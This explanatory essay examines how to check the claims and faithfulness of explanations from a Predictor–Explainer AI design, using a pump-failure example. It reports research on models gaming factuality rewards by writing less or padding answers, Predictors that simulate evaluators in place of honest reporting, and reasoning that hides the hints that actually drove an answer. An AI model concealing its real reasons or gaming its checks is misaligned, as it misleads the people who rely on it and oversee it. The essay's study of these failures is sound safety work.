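Suppose the Predictor gives each of 10,000 claims a probability of 0.95 and is perfectly calibrated, so 9,500 of them are true. If the Explainer picks 1% of the true claims and 4% of the false ones, readers see 95 true claims and 20 false ones. About 17% of the claims they see are false, although the Predictor gave each one a probability of 0.95 and is still calibrated on all 10,000.

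In general, if the Explainer is r times as likely to pick a false claim as a true one, the odds that a picked claim is false are

r × (1 − p) / p,

where p is the score. For p = 0.95, half the picked claims are false when r reaches 19.

The Explainer might select surprising claims, or claims that make a tidy story, which in some fields are more often false, even if it doesn't select claims for being false. But if an exact posterior gives each claim a probability of 0.95 on all the available evidence, the expected share of false claims under that posterior is 5%, however the Explainer uses that evidence to choose among them. The factor of four must therefore have another source. The Explainer may have had access to documents that weren't in the Predictor's context, or it may have learned where the network departs from the posterior. The data may also be misleading about the kind of claim that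 the Explainer tends to select.

An evaluator can remove the first of these advantages by putting everything the Explainer read into the context. To detect the others, the evaluator has to measure the error rate on claims the Explainer picked, because epistemic caution limits only the overall share of overconfident answers.

### Filter, ranking or reward

The factory could use the Predictor's scores to check one finished explanation, to choose the best of many drafts, or to train the Explainer. The risk from shared errors grows from the first of these uses to the last.

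A check on a single draft lets through any errors the Explainer happens to make that the Predictor shares. A false explanation is more likely to pass if the Explainer may keep rewriting failed drafts until one passes. Suppose the Predictor overrates 2% of false accounts of why a pump failed, so a false draft has a 2% chance of passing. If the Explainer tries 50 false drafts, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The factory should therefore limit and record the number of attempts.

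Ranking many drafts is a deliberate search, and it helps only if the model is better at checking claims than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) calls this difference the generation-verification gap. High accuracy in checking doesn't by itself show that the gap exists, because if 10% of the candidates are wrong, a checker that accepts everything is right 90% of the time.

Ranking can also favor explanations that make fewer claims, since this is an easy way to avoid false ones. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write ten answers to each question. They scored the answers with VeriScore, which checks each claim against search results, and trained the model on the most accurate answer. The share of supported claims rose from 45% to 56%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

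They then used the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. The accuracy part of the reward was F/(T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. One supported claim on its own earns 0.5 and fifty earn 0.98, so this formula discourages very short answers. Other versions added a bonus for detail or for relevance. The model earned the relevance bonus when a language model preferred its answer to the original model's. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer.

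| What the reward counted | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

In the second and third rows, the answers become more accurate and more detailed but less useful. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance bonus fixed most of this but slightly reduced accuracy.

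In a later replication, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one model with five published methods, including this one, and found no substantial improvement over the untrained model. The model trained with a method called FAITH had the highest accuracy on biographies because it wrote only about one sentence per person. Its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model. Some runs of another method, KnowRL, ended with the model refusing to answer.

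Amatya and colleagues also removed claims that were true but irrelevant. This lowered the accuracy of the longer answers by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions. The untrained model lost about as much, so training didn't create the padding, but a reward that counts true claims pays for it. (Their version of the method that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues proposed had only a tenth of the original training, so it doesn't refute the original gains.)

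In these experiments the checker could at least consult search results. If the reward were the Predictor's own score, training would also favour false claims that the Predictor scores too highly. Requiring every claim to pass would strengthen the pressure to write little, because each extra claim is another chance to fail.

The closest evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, who had models judge their own answers and fed the verdicts back to them over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the answers that were wrong at the start were still wrong at the end and approved by the model. The models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%. The experiment used feedback within a conversation, not training, but it shows how mistakenly approving an answer can keep a model from correcting it. It seems best to use the claim-level check only in the final filter and to train the Explainer on something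 else.

### Training the Predictor to approve

Engineers at a factory might get tired of rejected explanations and retrain the Predictor to accept more of them. If the training rewards approval, the easiest change is for the Predictor to assign a higher probability to whatever the Explainer writes. In the extreme case, the Predictor gives every claim a probability of 0.99 and the check rejects nothing. A milder bias is harder to notice, because the Predictor could remain accurate on ordinary questions and overestimate only the claims the Explainer makes most often. The forecasts would also get worse. If the Predictor now assigns a high probability to worn bearings, it will probably raise the pump's chance of failure too.

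Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of training. The objective, the update rule and the choice of which version to keep must not reward a Predictor for the effects of releasing its answers, which include getting an explanation approved. They also require that no training signal flow back from released predictions into the Predictor. One way they mention to prevent this is a stop-gradient, which lets one part of a system use a number without training the part that produced it.

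Blocking the feedback prevents the Predictor's errors from adapting to the Explainer, but it doesn't remove errors the Predictor already has. An Explainer trained on the Predictor's scores could still find those errors.

A false explanation may also get back into the Predictor more slowly, if engineers believe it and repeat it in reports that enter the dataset for a later training run. The design would record these reports as communication acts, but the next Predictor would still need to infer that twenty reports repeat one explanation and are not separate pieces of evidence.

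### Eliciting latent knowledge

A false claim could also pass the check even when the network has the information to reject it. Suppose engineers label photographs of seals as damaged or sound, and every label in the training data is right. One Predictor learns to report whether the seal is damaged, and another learns to report whether an engineer would call it damaged. They give the same answers in training but differ on a seal with a crack that engineers can't see in a photograph. The Predictor that imitates engineers will give "The seal is sound" a high probability, even if some part of the network has detected the crack.

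Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The task is to find a way to train a capable AI system to honestly report what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee honest answers. The proof represents the world as a causal diagram in which the developers observe only some of the variables, and the training reward can depend only on those. An answer is honest if it is the one the system considers most probable, given its own model of the world and what it observes. An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer the evaluator would consider most probable.

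Their main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions. If the training method doesn't favour any system over another that is equally capable, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system, because both earn the same reward on every training case. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system is an evaluation simulator, because copying the mistakes earns more reward than honesty does.

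Several assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in practice. The system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, each question clearly refers to one of them, and the system is never wrong about what it observes. Extending the result beyond these simplifications would require defining an honest answer for cases where the system's concepts don't match ours, which Friedl and colleagues leave to future work.

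Indifference is the assumption most open to challenge. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that examine the network's internal workings, or that favour honest systems for some other reason, such as simplicity. It also shows only that training *may* produce a simulator when the evaluator is perfect in training, not how likely this is. However, Friedl and colleagues say their results apply to systems that aren't agents, and they name the Scientist AI as an example.

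### The reply that coordinated errors are rare

Bengio and colleagues' answer to ELK is, in effect, that their training favours a Predictor that tracks the truth over one that tracks what an engineer would say. Their design treats the engineers' labels as communication acts, and "The seal is damaged" as a separate hidden statement that has to help explain the labels, leaks, pressure readings and later repairs. A Predictor that treated this statement as "An engineer would call the seal damaged" would explain the leaks badly, so the training objective should penalise it. This seems right where there is plenty of such evidence, but it is less convincing for damage that has left no other trace in the data.

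They also argue that a Predictor with a hidden aim would be very unlikely to emerge from training. To cause serious harm, it would have to underestimate that harm in a coordinated way across many queries. These departures from the posterior raise the training loss, and among Predictors with any given loss, only a tiny share should have errors in the required pattern. Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor by

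C × R.

R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. C is expected to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful effects.

In their example, a mental-health chatbot does serious harm only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 of its messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

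That number is tiny almost entirely because the errors are assumed to be independent, an assumption Bengio and colleagues make only for the illustration and not in the theorem. If a single misconception about, say, a drug's side effects could cause all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1%. So the argument is much stronger against deliberate deception than against a mistaken belief that affects many answers at once.

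Most shared errors, such as a single false claim about a seal, require no coordination. One such claim also hardly changes the average loss. If the data are misleading, as with the supplier's heat rating, the posterior contains the same error and the Predictor incurs no loss for repeating it. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes from their safety argument. They also say that ELK is "not fully resolved", because a network may contain beliefs that it can't express as statements.

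### Outside checks

Exposing an error that the Predictor shares requires evidence from another source, and documents are the easiest to use. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), a language model judges during training whether the supplied documents support each sentence of the reasoning, and the average result is added to the reward for a correct answer.

Document checks are better at confirming claims than at refuting them. Amatya and colleagues labelled 300 claims by hand and compared their labels with VeriScore's verdicts. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, partly because it rejects true claims that have no supporting document. The choice of documents also matters, since checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of search results lowered the accuracy of long answers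 by about twenty percentage points. Document checks can't catch a false claim if the Predictor's error came from the documents themselves, as with the heat rating, which is wrong in every manual.

The factory could settle that question by heating a spare seal and measuring when it fails. Jin and colleagues found that checking worked better when it relied on one observation that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival, made by an observer who hadn't seen either answer. In their experiment, this overturned 24% of the wrong answers that models had accepted and 12% of the right ones. Their observer was the same model in a new conversation, so a technician with a thermometer should do better.

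Measuring everything would cost too much, but the factory could test a random sample of the claims it releases. Of 100 tested claims with scores of 0.95, about 5 should be false. Finding 17 false claims would be very unlikely by chance and would suggest that the Explainer is selecting claims the Predictor overrates. Developers may not use such results to choose among versions of the Predictor, but they could raise the threshold or replace the Explainer.

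Outcomes provide a similar test for forecasts, but only after a delay. They are less useful for testing causal claims. If P-12 fails, the failure alone doesn't show whether heat or a manufacturing defect caused it.

A separately trained predictor is faster, but its value depends on how many errors it shares with the first. In the selection example, 20 of the 115 claims are false. If the second predictor accepts all the true claims and 10% of the false ones, 2 false claims remain and their share drops from 17% to 2%. If it accepts 60% of the false ones, 12 remain and their share is still 11%.

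The second predictor should therefore have a different developer and, as far as possible, different data. The factory should also measure the overlap directly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures it as the share of answer pairs with at least one wrong answer in which both models give the same wrong answer.

How the factory combines the verdicts also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions, so a rule that accepted an answer only when all 15 agreed would let through a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. It would also block many right answers, because a mistake by one weak model would be enough to reject them. The factory could send disputed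 claims to a technician instead of deleting them.

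## Whether a true explanation is also the real reason

A technician can confirm that P-12's seal is from the recalled batch, but no measurement of the pump can show that the recall is why the Predictor answered 33%. An explanation contains claims about the pump, and it also implies that the facts it cites produced the number. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the prediction. The claim-level check tests only the claims about the pump, so it doesn't test faithfulness.

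### Four combinations of truth and faithfulness

Suppose a firm called Norvik made the seal in P-12. Most of the Norvik seals in the training data came from recalled batches, so the network may have learned a shortcut. It would then give about 33% to any pump with a Norvik seal and an otherwise good record, whatever the batch. If the Explainer cites the seal's recall, its claim is true, but the recall isn't the reason for the number.

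A false explanation can also give the real reason for an answer. The Predictor gives "The bearings are worn" a probability of 0.03, because the maintenance log records new ones. But when the query is about failure, the network might respond to an old vibration report as if the bearings were still worn. An explanation that blames worn bearings would then describe the calculation correctly, even though the pump's bearings are not worn.

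| Explanation of the 33% | Probability of the claim | What produced the 33% | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seal is from the recalled batch. | 0.98 | The recalled batch | True and faithful |
| The seal is from the recalled batch. | 0.98 | The name Norvik | True but unfaithful |
| The bearings are worn. | 0.03 | The old vibration report | False but faithful |
| The bearings are worn. | 0.03 | The recalled batch | False and unfaithful |

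The claim-level check passes both explanations that cite the seal and rejects both that cite the bearings, regardless of what produced the number. In the third row, the check removes the best clue that the forecast is wrong.

How much this matters depends on what the engineer wants to know. If the engineer is only deciding about P-12, a true claim that supports the conclusion may be enough. But suppose P-13 has a Norvik seal from a sound batch, so the right answer is 6% and the shortcut gives 33%. An engineer who believed the explanation for P-12 would assume P-13 has some other fault, and might take a sound pump apart looking for it.

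The earlier test of support compares the answer when a claim is true with the answer when it is false. It detects the shortcut only if the network ignores the batch even when the query states it outright. But a network might use the batch when the query states it and rely on the manufacturer's name when the batch appears only deep in the paperwork. The recall would then pass the support test even though it had no effect on the original 33%.

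Most research on faithfulness concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists conditions for a faithful one. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite could change the answer. The answer must depend on the stated reasoning and not on something else. The text must include every important cause, though not every detail of the computation. The reasoning should also be sound, but this condition is applied less strictly because a model can accurately report bad reasoning.

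*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, which any explanation can have, from causal faithfulness, which requires the prediction to depend on the explanation. Only text written before the answer can be causally faithful. The Explainer's statements can therefore be causally faithful when the system averages over them, but not when the Explainer adds them after a single pass of the network.

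### Changing an input

The simplest test is to change one fact in P-12's file and ask again for the number and the explanation. If the evaluator replaces batch 41 with a sound batch and the number stays at 33%, the recall probably didn't produce it. If the evaluator changes the manufacturer's name instead and the number falls to 6%, the name produced the original 33%. A faithful explanation would mention Norvik before the change but not after.

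A model's general tendencies can shape both its answer and its explanation, so agreement between the two doesn't show that the explanation is the real reason. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore recommends changing only one fact in the input. That change must then have caused any systematic difference in the answer.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) turns this idea into a score. For each concept in a question, it measures how much changing the concept affects the answer, and how often the model's explanations cite the concept as a cause. The score is the correlation between the two. With the Norvik shortcut, the results might look like this (the numbers are fictitious):

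| Fact in the file | Effect on the chance of failure | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 0.27 | 5% |
| Pressure test | 0.10 | 60% |
| Seal batch | 0.02 | 95% |

The correlation is close to −1, so these explanations are about as unfaithful as they could be, although every fact they cite is true.

The model can also propose the change itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited an input to flip their own answer, and the evaluators tested whether it flipped. With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points. However, a successful edit shows only that the model can find something that would change its answer. Adding a mention of a hole in the casing to P-12's file would raise the forecast whether the original 33% came from the recall or from the name.

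This test also covers only the facts the evaluator thinks of changing, and the evaluator may not think of the manufacturer's name. Some changes produce cases that could not exist. When Harry Mayne and colleagues applied the method from *Walk the Talk?* to records of breast cancer patients, some of the edited records were medically inconsistent. Chatbots can also give different answers to the same question, so one changed answer may be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this variation and not rely on single runs. A single pass of the Predictor should always return the same number for the same query, but an average over sampled statements will vary a little.

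### Planting a cue

An evaluator can also add something to the context that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, the evaluator might show the model records of twenty pairs of pumps in which the first pump listed always failed, then ask about a new pair in which the first pump is sound. If the model's forecast that this pump will fail rises from 6% without the records to 30% with them, and the explanation mentions only the seal, the explanation has left out a cause.

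Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, using multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. An early study of reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, used six types of planted hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

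Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which answered 498 questions with and without hints in 41,832 runs. The hints included an opinion attributed to a professor, an answer hidden in metadata and information presented as improperly obtained. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. In those runs, the share of reasoning texts that acknowledged the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

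The type of hint mattered too. The models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time, and hints that appealed to someone's opinion 53.9%. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A good rate for one kind of cue is therefore weak evidence of a good rate for another. The rates also depend on how one judges whether a text acknowledges a hint. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

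*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that an explanation that leaves out a cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful. The text has to compress a large computation, so it will leave out some causes. To test this, Zaman and Srivastava had models answer each question 128 times. If a model omits a cue only for lack of room, some of its longer or differently worded attempts should mention it.

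For the small model Gemma 3 4B, when the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90%. The other two small models stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra attempts made little difference, so limited space doesn't explain those omissions well. (The automatic judge in this study was also poor at recognising mentions, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%.)

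An engineer usually reads one explanation, not sixteen. If that explanation leaves out the manufacturer's name, the engineer will be equally wrong about P-13 whether the model concealed the name or lacked the space to include it. The difference matters more to a developer, who can fix a lack of space by asking for more detail.

Passing the cue test doesn't show that the other reasons in the explanation are real. The test may also become less useful as models improve, because if a model ignores every cue, the evaluator has nothing to look for in its explanation.

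### Removing or altering the reasoning

If the reasoning comes before the answer, an evaluator can edit the reasoning directly. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting reasoning texts short, paraphrasing them and inserting mistakes. In the pump example, the evaluator might change "The seal is from the recalled batch" to "The seal is from an ordinary batch" and let the model continue. If it still answers 33%, the original sentence probably didn't affect its answer.

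The word "probably" is needed because a network can have several routes to the same answer. Barez and colleagues describe deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144. The model still answers 12, perhaps because it has also memorised the result. Blocking one route can also cause another to take over. Conversely, an edited text may be so unlike anything the model would write that it changes the answer just by confusing the model.

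Zaman and Srivastava applied two tests of this kind to reasoning texts that had failed the cue test. In one, they replaced the whole text with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In the other, they trained the model to forget a single step, then checked whether it answered differently without any reasoning text. In the dots test, more than 20% of the texts mattered in many settings, and 60% in one. In the forgetting test, at least half of the texts from Llama 3.2 3B contained a step that mattered. Gemma showed the reverse pattern, with higher rates on the dots test and lower rates on the forgetting test. Faithfulness scores from different tests are therefore not interchangeable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes such differences to the assumptions behind each test, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

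A more informative method measures how much of a cue's effect passes through the reasoning. Let p(input, reasoning) be the probability of an answer given both. Write x for the original input, x′ for the input with the cue, and c and c′ for the reasoning that the model wrote in each case. Then

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c),
indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c).

Suppose the forecast for a pump is 10% with no cue. It rises to 22% if the evaluator adds the cue but keeps the old reasoning, and to 18% if the evaluator removes the cue but keeps the reasoning written under its influence. The cue's direct effect, which bypasses the stated reasons, is 12 percentage points, and its indirect effect through the reasoning is 8 points.

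When the cue was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three small models on every task, even though they had selected reasoning texts that never mentioned the cue. The direct and indirect effects were often of similar size. When the cue was an answer hidden in metadata, the direct effect was generally larger. So the reasoning often carried some of the cue's influence on the answer, but much of that influence did not pass through it. Reasoning that carries a cue's influence without naming the cue also doesn't help a reader much.

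Even a large indirect effect doesn't show that the meaning of the words matters. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. They also cite experiments in which models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning. Writing out reasoning may help partly because it allows extra computation.

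### Predicting the model's other answers

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. If the Explainer attributes P-12's 33% to the recall, an observer will expect about 6% for P-13, but the Predictor answers 33%. An explanation that named Norvik would lead the observer to the right prediction.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. The researchers then paired each case with a second real case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five other language models acted as observers and guessed the original model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The test used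 7,000 pairs from seven datasets.

If observers are right with probability A without the explanation and B with it, the score is

(B − A) / (1 − A),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. For example, going from 80% to 86% gives a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, explanations also helped more when the model had stated higher confidence in its answer.

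But any sensible explanation might help an observer guess, even if it is unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
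| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations scored higher than those written by other models, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that others lack. But the other models' explanations scored about nine-tenths as high, so most of the benefit seems to come from good reasons that any capable model could have written, and only a small part from knowledge of the actual cause.

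The averages also hide some bad failures, as between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The average score on such dilemmas was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on questions about diabetes.

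Random variation in the models' answers accounts for some of the shortfall. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored only 77.8%, while its explanations scored 35.6%. The test is also limited because an explanation can describe a model's behaviour well enough to predict it without describing the mechanism, as an astronomer can predict eclipses from a table of past ones.

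Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compare a model's stated reason with one they infer from its choices. Language models from four families chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software systems, with each option rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model, with a weight for each attribute, to the choices on 400 problems per topic and tested it on 100 other problems.

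Suppose the fitted weights are 1.2 for efficacy and 0.9 for safety. If drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.2 to the choice of A and safety contributes 1.8, so the inferred main reason is safety. If the main reason given in the language model's explanation is efficacy, the explanation doesn't match the inferred reason.

The fitted model predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the main reason it inferred matched the stated one only 61.0% of the time. The match rate ranged from 36.8%, for GPT-5-nano choosing software with little reasoning, to 85.2%, for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with more reasoning. More reasoning raised the rate on every topic for three of the four families and lowered it for the fourth. The language models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border, so their stated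 reasons were plausible even when they didn't match the inferred ones.

The inferred reason isn't certain either. The fitted model got about a fifth of the choices wrong, so some of the mismatches are probably its mistakes. Still, an evaluator could use the same method on the Predictor by fitting its forecasts for many pumps to the facts in their files. If the manufacturer's name had a large weight and the batch a small one, the evaluator could detect the Norvik shortcut without reading an explanation.

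### Consistency is not the same as faithfulness

Developers can also train models to give explanations that match their behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model when its description of its own behaviour, given in one conversation, predicts what it does in another. The researchers tested this on 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. The model first learned to produce realistic sequences of flips for all 100 coins, but learned to state the bias of only 50. Of the other 50, the researchers used 40 for consistency training and kept 10 for the final test.

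At first, the model could imitate the coins but couldn't describe them. Consistency training raised the R² between its stated biases and its own flips on the 10 test coins from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect fit. A model that had learned the true biases of all 90 other coins reached 0.62. In a second experiment, models wrote rules for when they would refuse a request. An outside model using those rules predicted refusals with 36% accuracy before training and 92% after.

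The training can also change the behaviour to fit the description. Doing this cut the rate of harmful responses on a safety test from 15.0% to 0.5%. With a Predictor, however, the training should change only the explanations. If the Explainer blamed the night shift for P-12's condition, training the Predictor to match would make its forecasts depend on the night shift.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, measure how far an answer and its explanation depend on the same words in the question. They estimate how much each word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compare the two rankings. If "Norvik" ranks first for the forecast and "recalled" ranks first for the explanation, the agreement is low. Their collection covers over 85,000 decisions by two small Llama models, with five explanations for each decision.

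Agreement varied widely between explanations of the same answer. On one dataset, the average rank correlation was 0.05 for the worst of the five and 0.32 for the best. Training the models to prefer the best over the worst improved agreement on new topics as well, without reducing accuracy. But the improvement didn't carry over from one method of estimating a word's contribution to another, so the training may partly have taught the models to score well under a particular method. Agreement was largely unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

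Admoni and colleagues call this property self-consistency, citing an argument by Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank that many tests of faithfulness really measure whether a model's outputs agree with each other. The objection applies to some degree to every test that looks only at inputs and outputs. An Explainer could learn from thousands of past forecasts that the Predictor relies on manufacturers' names, and write "because Norvik made the seal" without access to the calculation for P-12. That explanation would pass most of these tests. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines an account as faithful if the chain of causes it describes matches the model's reasoning, and by that definition the explanation is faithful. But the Explainer inferred it from past forecasts, and the same inference may be wrong for an unusual pump where the Predictor did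 something else.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) bases this distinction on whether the real cause enters the computation that writes the explanation. A model could pass every behavioural test even if it doesn't, so checking requires changing the network's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) and observing the effect on the text. Barez and colleagues recommend such methods but warn that the most detailed ones scale poorly to large models and that changing one activation can have unintended effects on others.

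### Is the Explainer faithful by construction?

The Scientist AI seems to avoid much of this difficulty. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that humans must understand why the system produces its statements, and they call this a core safety requirement. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that the Explainer must state which latent variables it relies on, and that the probabilities of those statements "feed directly into the final prediction". This might make the explanation faithful by construction, as it is in at least one kind of system. Young describes a method that translates a question into a computer program and runs it, so the reader sees the program that produced the answer.

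The comparison holds for the top level of the Scientist AI's calculation. When the system averages over the statement about the recalled seal, it really does combine the two chances of failure, 1/3 and 1/17, into 0.328, and anyone with the trace can repeat the sum. With the Norvik shortcut, however, the network gives a 33% chance of failure whether or not the seal is from the recalled batch, because the manufacturer's name is in the context both times. The system then computes

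0.98 × 0.33 + 0.02 × 0.33 = 0.33.

The statement about the recall is true, appears in the trace and enters the calculation, but it makes no difference to the answer. A trace that lists only statements and their probabilities would look the same if the statement did matter. The trace therefore also has to include the conditional probabilities, which are 1/3 and 1/17 when the statement matters and 0.33 and 0.33 when it doesn't.

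If the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly coherent, the total would be the same whichever statements were averaged over. Removing the Explainer's statements would then never change the answer, so none of them would matter by the removal test. The statements affect the final number only to the extent that the Predictor is incoherent. If the direct answer is 25% and the average over seal batches is 32.8%, the Explainer's statements contribute 7.8 percentage points.

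"The recall produced the 33%" can mean that the forecast would be lower for a similar pump with an ordinary seal, or that the system would have answered differently if the Explainer hadn't proposed the statement. The structure of the calculation doesn't guarantee that either is true. An engineer usually wants to know whether the first is true, which depends on how the network uses the facts in the file.

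Bengio and colleagues also point out that the Explainer's statements help to train the Predictor, so the stated reasoning has to contribute to accuracy. This is a good reason to expect the statements to be useful on average, but it doesn't show that a particular statement produced a particular forecast.

### What remains hidden inside each probability

Even when the conditional probabilities are 1/3 and 1/17, the trace doesn't show why the first is 1/3 rather than 1/5, because the network produces that number in a single pass. The number might reflect the failure records of batch 41 or, again, Norvik's reputation. If it reflects Norvik's reputation, a recalled seal from another manufacturer would get a different number for no good reason.

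Barez and colleagues describe a simple case of such a hidden step. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that some parts of the network recognised a sum of something near 36 and something near 60, much like a lookup table, while others did more exact arithmetic. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. A trace that recorded "36 + 59 = 95" as one step would be correct, but it wouldn't show how the model did the addition.

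The Explainer could go down a level and propose reasons for the 1/3, such as "Seals from batch 41 crack above 80 degrees" and "P-12 runs above 80 degrees". Each of these has a probability of its own, and the network still has to supply the chance of failure for each combination of true and false. Every one of these numbers would come from another unexplained pass. More detail makes the hidden steps smaller and the trace longer, but it never removes them. (Some of what they contain may be knowledge that the network can't express in words at all.)

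The trace also doesn't record why the Explainer makes its choices, such as proposing the seal batch and not the manufacturer. If it never proposes "The seal is a Norvik seal" as a statement to vary, no trace will show how much the name matters. An evaluator has to change the name in the file to find out.

### What a summary loses

A full trace is also too long for most readers. The system may average over 200 sampled sets of statements, of which 150 mention the seal, 60 the bearings and 15 the operating temperature, but the engineer gets only a sentence about the seal. That sentence may be unfaithful even if the trace is faithful, because whoever or whatever writes it must decide which statements mattered most.

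Reasoning models' answers can omit influences that their private reasoning acknowledges. *Lie to Me* counted keywords and found that about 87.5% of the private reasoning texts acknowledged the planted hint, compared with about 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. In more than half of them, the answer alone did not reveal the hint's influence. In 11.8%, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it.

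Models differed widely. The reasoning and the answer diverged in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash and in 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but it may arise simply because answers are usually much shorter than reasoning texts and nobody had asked the models to list their influences in their answers.

For the Scientist AI, a summary that reports the calculation is easier to check than one that only describes the pump. "Changing the seal from ordinary to recalled raises the forecast from 6% to 33%" is a claim about numbers in the trace, so an ordinary program can compare it with the stored record without using the Predictor to judge it. The system should keep that record for every released forecast. A forecast made in a single pass has no such record, so the text should include a note that the Explainer wrote the reasons afterwards.

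## How true claims can still mislead a reader

Suppose the Explainer gives an engineer two reasons for P-12's forecast: "The pump passed its pressure test, and the same model has a clean record at other sites." The Predictor gives each claim a probability of 0.98, so the explanation passes. Both facts helped to produce the forecast, because without them the odds of failure would be 2 to 1 instead of 1 to 2. But an engineer who assumes that the pump has an ordinary seal will conclude from these facts that the chance of failure is 5.9% (odds of 1 to 16), while the Predictor's forecast is 33%.

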